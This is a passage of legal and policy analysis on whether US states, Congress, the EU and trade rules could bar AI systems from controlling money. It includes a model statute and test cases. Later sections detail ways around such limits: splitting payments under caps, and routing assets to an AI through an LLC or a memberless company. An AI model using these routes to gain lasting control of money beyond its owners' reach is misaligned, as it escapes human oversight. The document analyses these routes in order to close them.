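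Oklahoma's House passed a bill to deny AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told Public Radio Tulsa that he wanted to stop companies from blaming AI for accidents (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). The bill then stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel has proposed a law for the 2027 session stating that AI is not a person and cannot shield people from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026; Buczek, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, 2026).

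| State | Measure | Status by October 2026 | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Section 5-346 | Law since 2022 | Ownership, by denying personhood | Idaho Code |
| North Dakota | HB 1361 | Law since 2023 | Neither directly; defines "person" | North Dakota Legislative Assembly |
| Utah | HB 249 | Law since 2024 | Ownership, by denying legal rights | Utah Code |
| Tennessee | HB 849 and SB 837 | Law since April 2026 | Neither directly; defines "person" | FastDemocracy |
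| Ohio | HB 469 | Not enacted; can pass until the session ends in December | Ownership and company roles; control depends on how courts read its property clause | Ohio Capital Journal |
| Missouri | HB 1769 and similar bills | Not enacted | Ownership; denies the status of "controller" and requires oversight | Missouri House of Representatives |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate | Ownership, by denying legal rights | HPPR |
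| Wisconsin | AB 959 | Not enacted | Ownership, by denying legal rights | AI Frontiers |
| Washington and South Carolina | Bills using Utah's definitions | Not enacted | Ownership, by denying legal rights | The Regulatory Review |
| Kentucky | Camuel's proposal | Planned for 2027 | Ownership, by denying personhood | James |

None of the enacted laws stops a person from letting an AI system control money. AI Frontiers suggests that a targeted ban, for example on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market, would address the risks better than a general denial of personhood. A targeted ban would restrict banks and their customers, so it would have to survive legal challenges that the existing laws avoid.

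### What Congress could forbid

Congress needs a power listed in the Constitution, and the obvious one is its power to regulate commerce among the states. An owner would probably lose by arguing that an agent moving savings between the owner's own wallets takes no part in interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit marijuana grown at home for medical use because home growing as a whole could affect the national market. The Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools in *United States v. Lopez* (1995) because possessing a gun there was not an economic activity, but payments are plainly economic.

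Current federal bills have other aims. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list, includes a bill to raise penalties for financial crimes committed with AI. None of the consumer-protection bills it lists would stop AI systems from owning or controlling money.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court found a taking where the government required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. A ban on AI control of money would leave the money with its owner and prohibit one way of using it, so *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) is the closer case. There, federal law barred traders from selling objects made with eagle feathers, even if the feathers were older than the ban. The Court found no taking because the traders could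 still keep the objects or give them away, and it gave little weight to lost profits. Takings claims by wallet companies that lost business to a ban would fail for the same reasons. Congress could strengthen its position by giving owners time to move their money out of an agent's control.

Owners might also argue that a ban arbitrarily limits their freedom to manage their affairs. Courts have rarely accepted this argument against economic rules since the 1930s. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from putting old lenses into new frames without a prescription, even though the Court thought the law might often be wasteful.

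A free speech claim would be harder to dismiss. US appeals courts have held that computer code can be speech, so the developers of an open-source agent such as OpenClaw could argue that a ban stops them from publishing their work. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that code deserves protection but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. The restriction had to serve a substantial government interest unrelated to expression and be no broader than necessary.

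In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), an even closer case, a company sold software that generated signals to buy and sell currency futures, and advised customers to follow them without question. The same appeals court held that signals used in this mechanical way were not protected speech. An instruction that an agent sends to a payment network has even less claim to protection, because no human reads it before the money moves. A ban on making payments with an agent should therefore survive a free-speech challenge, though a ban on publishing the agent's code might not.

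Congress would also need better evidence than the states have collected. The sponsor of Idaho's law denying personhood to nonhumans told her colleagues that nobody in the state was seeking it, and Liebman finds that the sponsor's examples from elsewhere, including a planned robot brothel in Texas, misdescribed the law. Weak evidence does little harm to a law that denies personhood, but a court applying the test from *Corley* would want to know what losses a ban on AI systems controlling money was meant to prevent.

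### Gaps in regulators' authority

Agencies already have power over many of the firms that AI agents use. Bank regulators supervise banks, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises brokers and investment advisers, and the Treasury enforces identity checks at banks and exchanges. But someone who puts a private key on a home computer and lets an agent spend with it is generally not running a financial firm, so no financial regulator licenses or inspects that person. Regulators also cannot treat the agent itself as the firm, because the rules under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, apply to individuals, organisations and other entities with legal personality.

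An agency might try to fill the gap by ordering every bank to refuse payments that software initiates. To challenge the order, banks would rely on *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could make a decision of great economic and political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The agency would do better with a smaller rule that fits an existing power, such as a duty on banks to find out whether software operates an account. Even the Treasury's broad sanctions powers have limits. In 2024 an appeals court ruled against sanctions on the unchangeable smart contracts of Tornado Cash, a mixing service. A direct ban on owners would need a new act of Congress.

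### What a state could forbid

States have general authority over property, contracts and crime, so they do not need a listed power to impose a ban. But the Constitution limits their power to impair existing contracts, a restriction that does not apply to Congress, and a ban would end many agreements between wallet companies and their users. In *Sveen v. Melin* (2018), the Supreme Court let Minnesota apply a new rule on divorce to an old life insurance policy because the rule did not substantially impair the contract. Even a substantial impairment is lawful if it is a reasonable way to serve a significant public purpose. A state could reduce the legal risk by letting current agreements run for a limited time.

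Courts also read the Commerce Clause as limiting states even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A California wallet company might argue that it cannot tell where an agent or its owner is, so an Ohio ban would in effect govern its business everywhere. A federal trial court accepted a similar argument against a New York internet law in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997).

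The argument has been weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in tight confinement, although most of the farms were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the farmers' challenge and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere. A state ban on AI systems controlling money would be safest if it treated local and outside companies alike and applied only to residents' money.

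National banks have a stronger objection, because they operate under federal charters. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a state may not prevent or significantly interfere with a national bank's exercise of its powers. A bank could argue that accepting payment instructions from a customer's software is part of taking deposits and making payments, and cite *Franklin National Bank v. New York* (1954), where the Court stopped New York from forbidding national banks to advertise "savings" accounts. The state would answer that it regulates customers, not banks, and that *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024) requires courts to look closely at how much a law interferes. That answer is plausible for a rule against giving an agent the only copy of a private key, which hardly touches banking, but much less plausible for a rule that makes banks refuse every agent.

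State lawmakers also have to consider President Trump's executive order of December 2025. HPPR, a public radio network, reports that the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". The order also told the Commerce Department to list problematic laws, and threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states that have them. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. By 22 June 2026, it had not indicated that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order.

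The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and would rely on the same arguments about commerce and banks. States could also challenge the threat to withhold grants. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), an appeals court held that the president could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authority from Congress.

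Supporters say the order does not affect personhood bills. Maynard told HPPR that none of his bills regulated how businesses use AI. The sponsor of Missouri's Senate bill also denied any conflict, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026), but a business lobbyist told the same committee that the bill's unclear definitions would deter investment. A ban on AI systems controlling money would be more likely to conflict with the order than these bills because it would regulate business directly, though a state could present it as a law against fraud.

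Congress could override state AI laws, which the order cannot do. The administration has urged Congress to do so, but leading members of both parties strongly criticized a bipartisan House draft in June. The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress may not order states not to legislate, but may displace state law by setting rules for private companies.

### The European Union and its members

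EU institutions can legislate only where the treaties give them power, and the treaties leave systems of property ownership to the member states. A rule that software cannot own property would therefore be mainly national law. To ban AI systems from controlling money, the EU would probably use its power to harmonise rules for the internal market. Opponents could cite the *Tobacco Advertising* judgment of 2000, in which the EU's Court of Justice annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did nothing to help trade between members. In *Swedish Match* (2004), however, the Court upheld an EU ban on a type of oral tobacco because national laws on it differed and were obstructing trade. An EU ban on control by AI systems would have a firmer legal basis once several members had adopted conflicting rules.

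A member state that acted alone would face more obstacles. The treaties prohibit restrictions on movements of capital and payments between members, so an investor in France could challenge a Spanish ban for keeping out money managed by AI. Spain could rely on exceptions for public policy and the supervision of financial institutions, but its law would have to be precise. In *Église de scientologie* (2000), the Court rejected a French system that required approval for foreign investments threatening public policy, because it did not tell investors which investments needed approval. A ban on AI "control" that did not define the term could fail for the same reason.

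The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property but lets the law regulate its use in the general interest. The nearest precedent is *Hauer* (1979), decided before the Charter. A German landowner challenged a temporary European ban on planting new vines, and the Court upheld it as a restriction on how she could use her land rather than a confiscation. The ban still had to be proportionate, which means that a measure must serve its aim, go no further than necessary and not impose an excessive burden.

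A full ban on AI control is vulnerable to this test because opponents could point to a spending limit as a less restrictive measure. A ban only on control that no human can revoke is easier to defend. An expiry date would also help. The Regulatory Review suggests that personhood laws should lapse after ten years unless lawmakers renew them. The idea suits a ban on control better than it suits personhood laws, because the evidence about what agents do with money is changing quickly.

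The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, does not prohibit AI systems from managing money. Its opening recital says that it stops member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows them to. A company could argue that a national ban on agents that pay is such a restriction. In *Ratti* (1979), the Court held that Italy could not apply stricter labelling rules to solvents that already met a European directive. A government might reply that its ban concerns property and payments, which the AI Act does not harmonise. That reply is stronger for a rule on legal title than for a rule that names AI systems and forbids people to use them.

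### Trade commitments

Countries in the World Trade Organization have promised to open some of their service markets to each other, and many of those promises cover financial services. A ban can break such a promise even if it treats foreign and domestic companies alike. In *US – Gambling* (2005), the organisation's Appellate Body ruled that a US ban on remote gambling amounted to a quota of zero, which broke a US commitment to give foreign suppliers access. A foreign company that manages money through AI agents could persuade its government to bring a similar case.

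The defending country would rely on the prudential exception, which lets governments act to protect investors and depositors or to keep the financial system sound and stable, as long as they do not use it to avoid their commitments. The leading case is *Argentina – Financial Services*, in which Panama challenged Argentine measures against countries that did not share tax information. In 2015 the panel required a rational connection between a measure and its prudential reason, and found none for Argentina's rules on reinsurance and access to its capital market. The Appellate Body later reversed other parts of the decision, but agreed that the exception can cover any type of measure affecting the supply of financial services.

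A ban meant to prevent fraud or market crashes fits this exception well if the government can explain how AI control causes the harm. A ban meant to stop AI systems from gaining lasting power fits less easily, because that danger goes beyond depositors and financial stability. The government might have to rely on the separate public order exception, which requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A country that loses a dispute can also delay the result by appealing, which can leave the ruling without legal effect because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

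## Defining what counts as controlling money

People who face a penalty for letting an AI system control money need to know beforehand which arrangements are illegal. The definition must therefore specify which AI systems and assets the law covers, how much influence over a payment counts as control, and which uses are exempt. A mistake in any of these can make the ban too broad or easy to evade. If the law covers all software, it bans standing orders for rent. If it covers only bank accounts, an owner can move the money into cryptocurrency. If control means having the password, an AI system can still tell a clerk what to pay. An exemption for small payments achieves little if an AI system can make an unlimited number of them.

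### What "controlling" means in Ohio's bill

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* uses "controlling" without defining it. Under the bill, no AI system may be "recognized" as a legal entity "capable of owning, controlling, or holding title" to property, such as financial accounts and digital assets.

The text of the Ohio bill does not support the claim in Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban* that AI systems would not be able to manage bank accounts. The main verb is "recognized", and judges and officials recognise legal entities, so the clause bars them from treating an AI system as an entity with certain legal capacities. It imposes no duty or prohibition on account holders.

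Other parts of the bill support this reading. The clause on company offices forbids AI systems to "serve" as directors or managers, which is an activity, and makes any such appointment void. The property clause neither forbids an activity nor declares anything void, and it carries no penalty. Its second half deals with assets that an AI system has "managed", which would be odd if managing them were illegal. The bill also requires owners to supervise any AI system that is likely to affect property. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the legislature's research service, likewise lists "controller" among the statuses that an AI system could not have.

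The word "control" still has a purpose under this reading, because commercial law treats control as a legal status and not just a fact. Under Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on commerce that states enact, a buyer who obtains "control" of a digital asset in good faith can take it free of other people's claims. Ohio's clause would stop an AI system from claiming that advantage, but an owner could still let the system make payments. To forbid that, a legislature has to address people, with words such as "no person may let an AI system".

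Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* argues that the Ohio bill defines AI broadly enough to cover any program that follows rules, including smart contracts. A smart contract controls digital assets and often has no single owner once it is running, so the group fears that Ohio law could make it void. That would affect lending programs and escrow programs, which hold a buyer's money until the seller delivers.

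The bill's attribution clause assigns assets that an AI system manages to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. So even if a smart contract counted as AI, the money in it would still have an owner, and nothing in the property clause makes the contract void. But the attribution clause, like Missouri's, ignores existing owners. If 200 people each put $1,000 into a lending program, the clause, read literally, would assign the whole $200,000 to the developer or operator, whose creditors could then try to seize it.

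The objection is stronger as a criticism of the definition. Ohio's bill covers systems that can simulate humanlike functions such as problem solving, including by "rules-based logic". It doesn't specify how much problem solving is enough, so it could cover a program that releases a payment on a fixed date, which hardly simulates thought. The Ohio Capital Journal reports that Cory Scott of Cleveland State University thought spellcheck and GPS navigation would qualify. The sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, promised to tighten the wording. The Ohio House of Representatives' page for *House Bill 469* lists three hearings, the last in November 2025.

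A committee in Missouri found a partial solution. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* has almost the same property clause as Ohio's bill but borrows its definition of AI from federal law. That definition covers systems that build a model from what they perceive and use it to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it should exclude a program that simply makes a payment on a fixed date.

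### Definitions already in use

Lawmakers and researchers have defined several ideas similar to controlling money, although none was writing a ban. One is algorithmic trading, defined in MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets. According to Hogan Lovells' *MiFID II Algorithmic Trading* (2016), the term covers trading in which a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders", such as timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. It excludes programs that only send orders to a market or process completed trades.

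ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, said in non-binding guidance in February that a firm does not escape the definition by having a trader approve every order. The text, reproduced in RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), explains that even with approval, the software has still chosen the price or quantity. The firm is outside the definition only if the software merely points out an opportunity and the trade itself is not algorithmic. The UK version of a supplementary regulation, in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* (2020), similarly treats human intervention as limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage from starting an order to executing it.

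A ban could adapt an idea from MiFID II, the EU directive on financial markets, and treat whoever chooses the details of a payment as controlling it. The ban would then cover a company whose clerk enters every payment that an AI system proposes. But MiFID II covers only financial instruments, not ordinary payments, and it includes simple programs as well as AI. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, observes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. Such a broad definition is reasonable in a law that requires firms to test their software, but a ban with the same scope would stop most professional trading.

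MiFID II also defines a narrower category, high-frequency trading. According to JWG, a firm that follows financial regulation, the definition covers trading that uses equipment designed to reduce delay, involves no human intervention in individual trades, and sends messages at a high rate. JWG expected the EU to set the threshold at four messages a second. This definition would suit a legislature worried about sudden crashes, but it would miss slower AI systems that all make the same trade because they run on the same model.

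The US market access rule uses the phrase "direct and exclusive control", which sounds well suited to a ban, for limits on risk rather than for money. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires a broker with access to an exchange to keep certain of these limits under such control. *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), by staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains that the broker must be able to monitor the limits directly and that generally only the broker may adjust them. A broker could therefore let an AI system choose every trade and still comply.

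The phrase is more useful as a test of whether a spending limit is real. A limit is real only if the agent cannot raise it. Even some regulated firms fail this test, according to *Market Access Rule*, a report by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. These firms let an exchange set the financial thresholds for their orders without taking part in the decision.

UCC Article 12 comes closest to describing the power that a private key gives. The Transactional Lawyer (2022) explains that amendments in 2022 created a new type of property, the "controllable electronic record", and uses Bitcoin as its example. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026), says that a person has control if the person:

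- can enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record;
- has the exclusive power to stop others from enjoying that benefit and to transfer control; and
- can readily show that they have these powers, for example with a cryptographic key.

A power can be exclusive even if two people share it or a program can move the asset automatically. An owner who uses a smart contract can therefore keep control, which addresses the smart-contract objection better than Ohio's attribution clause does. If two people must both sign, each has control, but if Ann needs Ben's signature and Ben can act without her, Ann does not have control.

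If Ben were an AI agent, this rule would identify an owner who has lost the power to take the money back. But under Article 12, only a "person" can have control. If an agent has the only copy of a private key, the agent cannot have control, and the owner may not have it either. A ban could use the same test but expressly include AI systems. It would still need another rule for bank deposits, which Article 12 does not cover, and for agents that spend money their owners can also move.

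The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that independently starts an action or responds to records, without review or action by an individual. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted the Act. The Act's commentary describes the program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. It also says AI might one day let such agents act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves courts to adapt the definition.

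This definition is too broad for a ban because it includes the checkout page of an online bookshop, one of the commentary's own examples. It also leaves out cases where a clerk enters whatever an AI system proposes, because an individual has acted. The Act exists to make automated contracts binding. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule. A state ban should therefore punish the owner and leave the contract valid, so that a seller who could not tell that the buyer was software still gets paid.

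A definition written for AI agents comes from Mao and colleagues. An autonomous financial agent, in their review, runs on at least one large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, and meets four conditions:

1. It keeps assets or payment credentials over time.
2. It plans and executes transactions independently.
3. It needs no human approval for each transaction.
4. It deals with outside systems, such as exchanges or other agents.

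The review excludes tools that wait for a human to confirm, trading bots that follow fixed rules, and chatbots that only give advice. Those exclusions would protect standing orders and simple smart contracts, but a law that used this definition would be easy to avoid. It would not cover a trading model that is not a language model, and a firm could avoid it by paying someone to click "approve".

| Definition | Deciding factor | Would catch | Would miss |
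|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading, MiFID II | Whether software sets any detail of an order | A fund manager who approves the software's trades | Ordinary payments |
| "Direct and exclusive control", market access rule | Who can change the risk limits | Limits that a customer or an exchange can change | Software that chooses every trade within the limits |
| Control, UCC Article 12 | Who can use, withhold and transfer the asset | People with a private key | AI systems, and bank deposits |
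| Electronic agent, Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Whether an individual reviews or acts | Online checkouts, payroll and standing orders | A clerk who follows the software |
| Autonomous financial agent, Mao and colleagues | Four conditions together | A language model that trades from its own wallet | Other types of AI, and nominal approvals |

### A model clause

The draft below combines parts of these definitions. The dollar figures are illustrative, and the draft assumes a separate section sets the penalties.

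> 1. No person may let an AI system control money unless this section allows it.
> 2. An AI system controls money if it determines whether, when, whom or how much to pay. It does not matter who owns the money or has the key, card or login.
> 3. An AI system may make a payment if a named person who is free to refuse has seen the amount and the recipient and approved the payment beforehand. The person may approve a list of payments together.
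> 4. An AI system may make a payment without approval if the payment is no more than $100 and the system can draw on no more than $1,000.
> 5. A financial regulator may license a firm to let an AI system exceed these limits, if the firm sets other limits that the system cannot change.
> 6. Despite paragraphs 3 to 5, no person may let an AI system control any sum that no human can take back.
> 7. "AI system" means software that uses a model learned from data to decide how to reach a goal. It does not include a program that only follows fixed rules that a person has adopted. "Money" means bank deposits, electronic money, cryptocurrency and other transferable digital tokens. "Payment" means any transfer of money, including to buy securities.

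The exclusion for fixed rules keeps ordinary banking legal. The words "that a person has adopted" prevent an agent from escaping the ban by writing a simple payment script, but a company can still use payroll software that an AI system helped to write. The exclusion makes the clause less useful for protecting markets, because a program with fixed rules can also make a crash worse. A legislature that wanted to protect markets would have to include such programs when they trade fast or in large amounts.

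The definition of money leaves out houses and patents, which an AI system cannot sell quickly without human help. It also leaves out gift cards and prepaid computing services unless the holder can transfer them. A legislature that wants to stop AI systems from gaining power could add non-transferable prepaid computing to the definition.

Human approval makes a payment legal under the draft, although ESMA would still call a trade algorithmic if a human had approved it. The draft is more lenient because a firm that falls within its definition has to stop, whereas ESMA's definition requires a firm to test and document its software. This leniency depends on the approvals being genuine, which an investigator would have to establish from evidence.

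A drafter can look to EU rules on payment security for further exemptions. Banks in the EU must normally check a payer's identity with two separate proofs, such as a password and a phone. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* sets out when they may skip this check. They may skip it for contactless payments up to €50 and online payments up to €30, both with further limits on repeated use. They may also skip it for regular payments of the same amount to the same payee, payments to payees on a list the customer has created, and transfers between a customer's own accounts at one bank.

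The exemption for regular payments would suit an AI law. An agent could arrange a monthly rent payment, a human would approve the first one, and later payments could go through automatically. A list of trusted payees is riskier. The EU rules require a full identity check whenever the customer changes the list, and an AI law would have to stop the agent from adding payees. It should also keep cryptocurrency exchanges off the list, because an agent that can pay an exchange can use a bank balance to buy tokens and send them anywhere.

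A drafter should not copy the exemption for transfers between a customer's own accounts. The exemption is safe when the customer moves the money, but an agent could use it to refill its spending account repeatedly from the owner's savings, so the balance limit would no longer cap the agent's total spending.

The EU rules also tie an exemption to a firm's fraud rate. Payment firms may skip the identity check for transactions they assess as low risk. If a firm's fraud rate stays above a reference level for two consecutive quarters, it loses the exemption for that type and size of payment. It can regain the exemption after one quarter at or below the reference level. Legislators could similarly require a wallet company to seek approval even for small payments if its customers' agents lose too much money.

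### Ten test cases

The table applies the draft to ten arrangements. Small changes in the facts would alter several of the results.

| Case | Assumed facts | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order | Pays a landlord $1,200 every month | Legal | It is a fixed rule that the owner adopted |
| Robo-adviser | A learned model rebalances a client's $20,000 portfolio | Needs a licence | Nobody approves each trade |
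| High-frequency trader | A learned model sends many orders a second | Needs a licence | Nobody could approve orders at that speed |
| Automated market maker | A smart contract swaps tokens by a fixed formula | Legal | It is not an AI system |
| Shopping agent with $50 | Uses a prepaid card that the owner can cancel | Legal | It is within both limits |
| Corporate treasury agent | Pays invoices of $40,000 without approval | Illegal without a licence | The payments exceed the limit |
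| Agent with its own wallet | Has the only copy of the key to $50 | Illegal | No human can take the money back |
| AI-advised fund | The manager approves every trade that the model proposes | Legal on paper | A named person approves each trade |
| Payroll system | Multiplies hours by pay rates and pays 400 employees | Legal | It is a fixed rule that the employer adopted |
| AI-run company | An AI system pays suppliers $5,000 each from the company's account, without approval | Illegal without a licence | The company lets the system control its money |

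An automated market maker holds a pool of two tokens and trades them with anyone who asks. In a common design, the product of the two quantities must stay the same, apart from fees. Suppose the pool has 10 ether and 20,000 USDC, so the product is 200,000. If a buyer takes 1 ether, 9 remain, and the pool must then hold 200,000 ÷ 9, or about 22,222 USDC, so the buyer pays about 2,222 USDC. The program controls money in the ordinary sense, but every price follows from a formula that its developer published. If the developer let a learned model adjust the formula, the model would be setting the amounts, and the draft would apply.

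A similar distinction affects robo-advisers, automated services that invest customers' savings. Many could use a fixed rule to keep a customer's portfolio at 60% shares and 40% bonds, and would then need no licence. A payroll system would lose its exclusion if a learned model set the bonuses, but a manager could approve the whole list of payments at once.

The shopping agent is legal only because the card itself holds no more than $50. If the owner instead gave it a debit card for an account containing $6,000 and told it to spend no more than $50, the arrangement would be illegal because the agent could draw on more than $1,000. The rule is this strict because an instruction does not limit the loss if the agent misunderstands it or a thief replaces it. An agent can also send too much by mistake, as Lobstar Wilde did when it was trying to send a small sum.

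The agent with its own wallet breaks the law with only $50 in it, which seems a small sum to punish, but the owner can comply at no cost by keeping a copy of the private key. Either of them could then move the money, and the usual limits would apply. The agent might still move it first, so the copy doesn't guarantee that the owner can recover the money.

The draft is weakest on the AI-advised fund and the AI-run company. The fund is legal even if its manager has never refused a trade, unless an investigator can prove that the manager was not free to refuse or did not look at the amounts. The AI-run company clearly breaks the rule, but if it has no human members or directors, there may be nobody to punish except the company.

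### How splitting payments defeats the limit

The draft limits each payment and the balance at any one time, but not the total over time. Suppose the corporate treasury agent has to pay a supplier $40,000. The company gives it a $1,000 wallet that refills automatically from the company's bank account when empty. The agent sends ten payments of $100, waits for the refill and starts again. After 40 rounds it has paid the whole invoice in 400 payments, none of them approved by a person. A court might decide that the agent could draw on the bank account as well as the wallet, but a good law would not leave that to a court. The company could also split the invoice among 40 agents, each with its own $1,000 wallet.

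Splitting a payment to stay under a limit costs little where the network fee is close to zero, as it is for x402 payments. It also happens under existing limits on card payments. The EU's contactless exemption lets a bank limit either the total spent since the last identity check, to €150, or the number of payments, to five. The European Banking Authority (EBA) confirmed that a bank need not apply both limits. If a bank limits only the number, a customer can make five payments of €50, or €250 in total. The EBA's *Application of the low-value contactless exemption* adds that a plastic card and its digital copy on a phone have separate counts, even if both draw on one account, so a customer with both can spend €500 without a check.

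The EU counts also restart after every identity check. That makes sense for a shopper, who has just proved who they are, but it would be a mistake for an agent, because an owner who approved one large purchase would also give the agent a new allowance for small purchases the owner had not seen.

US market rules deal with splitting more directly. The market access rule requires brokers to block orders that are too large individually "or over a short period of time", and to set a total credit limit for each customer. If a broker uses several separate control systems, SEC staff expect it to coordinate them. A repaired version of paragraph 4 can follow the same approach:

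> 4. An AI system may make a payment without approval if:
>
> (a) the payment is no more than $100, counting all payments for the same purchase or debt as one;
>
> (b) this payment and all others that AI systems have made from the owner's money without approval in the past 30 days total no more than $1,000; and
>
> (c) AI systems can draw on no more than $1,000 of the owner's money in total, including any account that refills theirs.
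>
> "Owner" includes all people and companies under common control. Approving one payment does not restart the count. If earnings or rising prices take the balance above the limit, the owner has three days to remove the excess.

Under this version, the treasury agent's first payment of $100 is illegal because it is part of a $40,000 debt. If the agent disguised the payments as separate purchases, the 30-day total would stop it after the tenth payment, and paying the $40,000 would take more than three years. Because the total covers the past 30 days and not a calendar month, an agent cannot spend $1,000 on the last day of June and another $1,000 on the first day of July. The three-day rule protects owners such as the one behind Terminal of Truths, whose agent's tokens could rise in value above the limit overnight.

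All ten results in the table stay the same, although the shopping agent now has to share the $1,000 total with the owner's other agents. The repair mainly burdens businesses that make many small purchases. A research firm whose agents pay ten cents for each piece of data would reach the limit after 10,000 purchases in 30 days. The legislature could let a person at the firm approve a monthly budget for a named seller, which would be a capped version of the EU's trusted payee exemption.

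The 30-day total is also harder to enforce than the $100 limit on single payments. A bank can check whether one payment is over $100, but it cannot see what the owner's agents have spent through other banks. The firm that put the question to the EBA argued that, even within one card account, no widespread system let card issuers count contactless payments across several devices, online and offline, and in different currencies. A bank or wallet company could therefore apply the 30-day total only to its own accounts, and the owner would have to track the rest.

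## Stopping companies from being used to avoid the ban

An AI-run company breaks the model clause, but a fine achieves little if the company has nothing to pay it with and no human had a duty to stop the breach. This gives anyone who wants an AI system to have lasting control of assets a reason to put a company between the system and the people behind it.

### How a company hands its money to an AI system

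In the United States the simplest vehicle is a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members and normally do not answer for its debts. The arrangement takes five steps:

1. A founder files a short form with a state. Delaware and Wyoming do not require the form to name the owner, according to Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*.
2. The founder transfers $100,000 to the company, which now has title to it.
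3. The founder signs an operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC. It obliges the manager to carry out whatever an AI system decides.
4. A human passes the bank's identity check, opens an account in the company's name and gives the system the login.
5. The founder stops reviewing the payments.

State laws that deny personhood to AI do not stop an AI system from controlling a company's assets, because the company holds title to them. A corporation is slightly less convenient for this purpose than an LLC because Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but a human director can vote for everything the AI system proposes.

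### The company with no members

After step 5 a human still owns the company and could take the money back. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that the founder could also resign as a member. The operating agreement would stay in force, and the company would keep following the AI system with no owner.

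The obvious obstacle is that LLC statutes are written for companies with members. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without one. But the Act lets an operating agreement override most of its rules, and the 90-day rule is not among the listed exceptions, so Bayern concludes that the founder can override it before leaving. He has also suggested a fallback in which two LLCs own each other, so that each has a member but no human owns either.

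Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied in 2018 that courts would not read the statutes this way. An operating agreement is an agreement among members, and a legislature that let members vary the rules for their own company probably did not mean to let a company exist without members. In practice, a bank may also close an account when nobody can answer its questions, and a state can cancel a company that stops paying its taxes. Bayern can answer that software can pay a tax bill, and that the law already tolerates ownerless bodies such as charitable foundations, although foundations have human directors.

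No US court is known to have decided the point. John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, repeat a milder version of the claim in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They cite Nay's 2023 argument that nothing in several states' law clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. A legislature can settle this without waiting for a court by requiring a company to dissolve when its last member leaves, and requiring every chain of ownership to end in a human. The ownership rule would also catch two companies that own each other.

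### Why LoPucki expects prohibition to fail

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and was pessimistic about its implications. He argued that most countries' company forms already allow algorithmic entities, meaning legal entities that no human controls. He also argued that governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and that a company can move its registration quickly.

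Governments also compete for registrations because companies pay them fees and taxes. If Ohio refused to register algorithmic entities, a founder could register one in a more permissive state and still do business in Ohio. Ohio would lose the revenue without keeping the company out, so LoPucki thought it virtually impossible for any single government to regulate algorithmic control.

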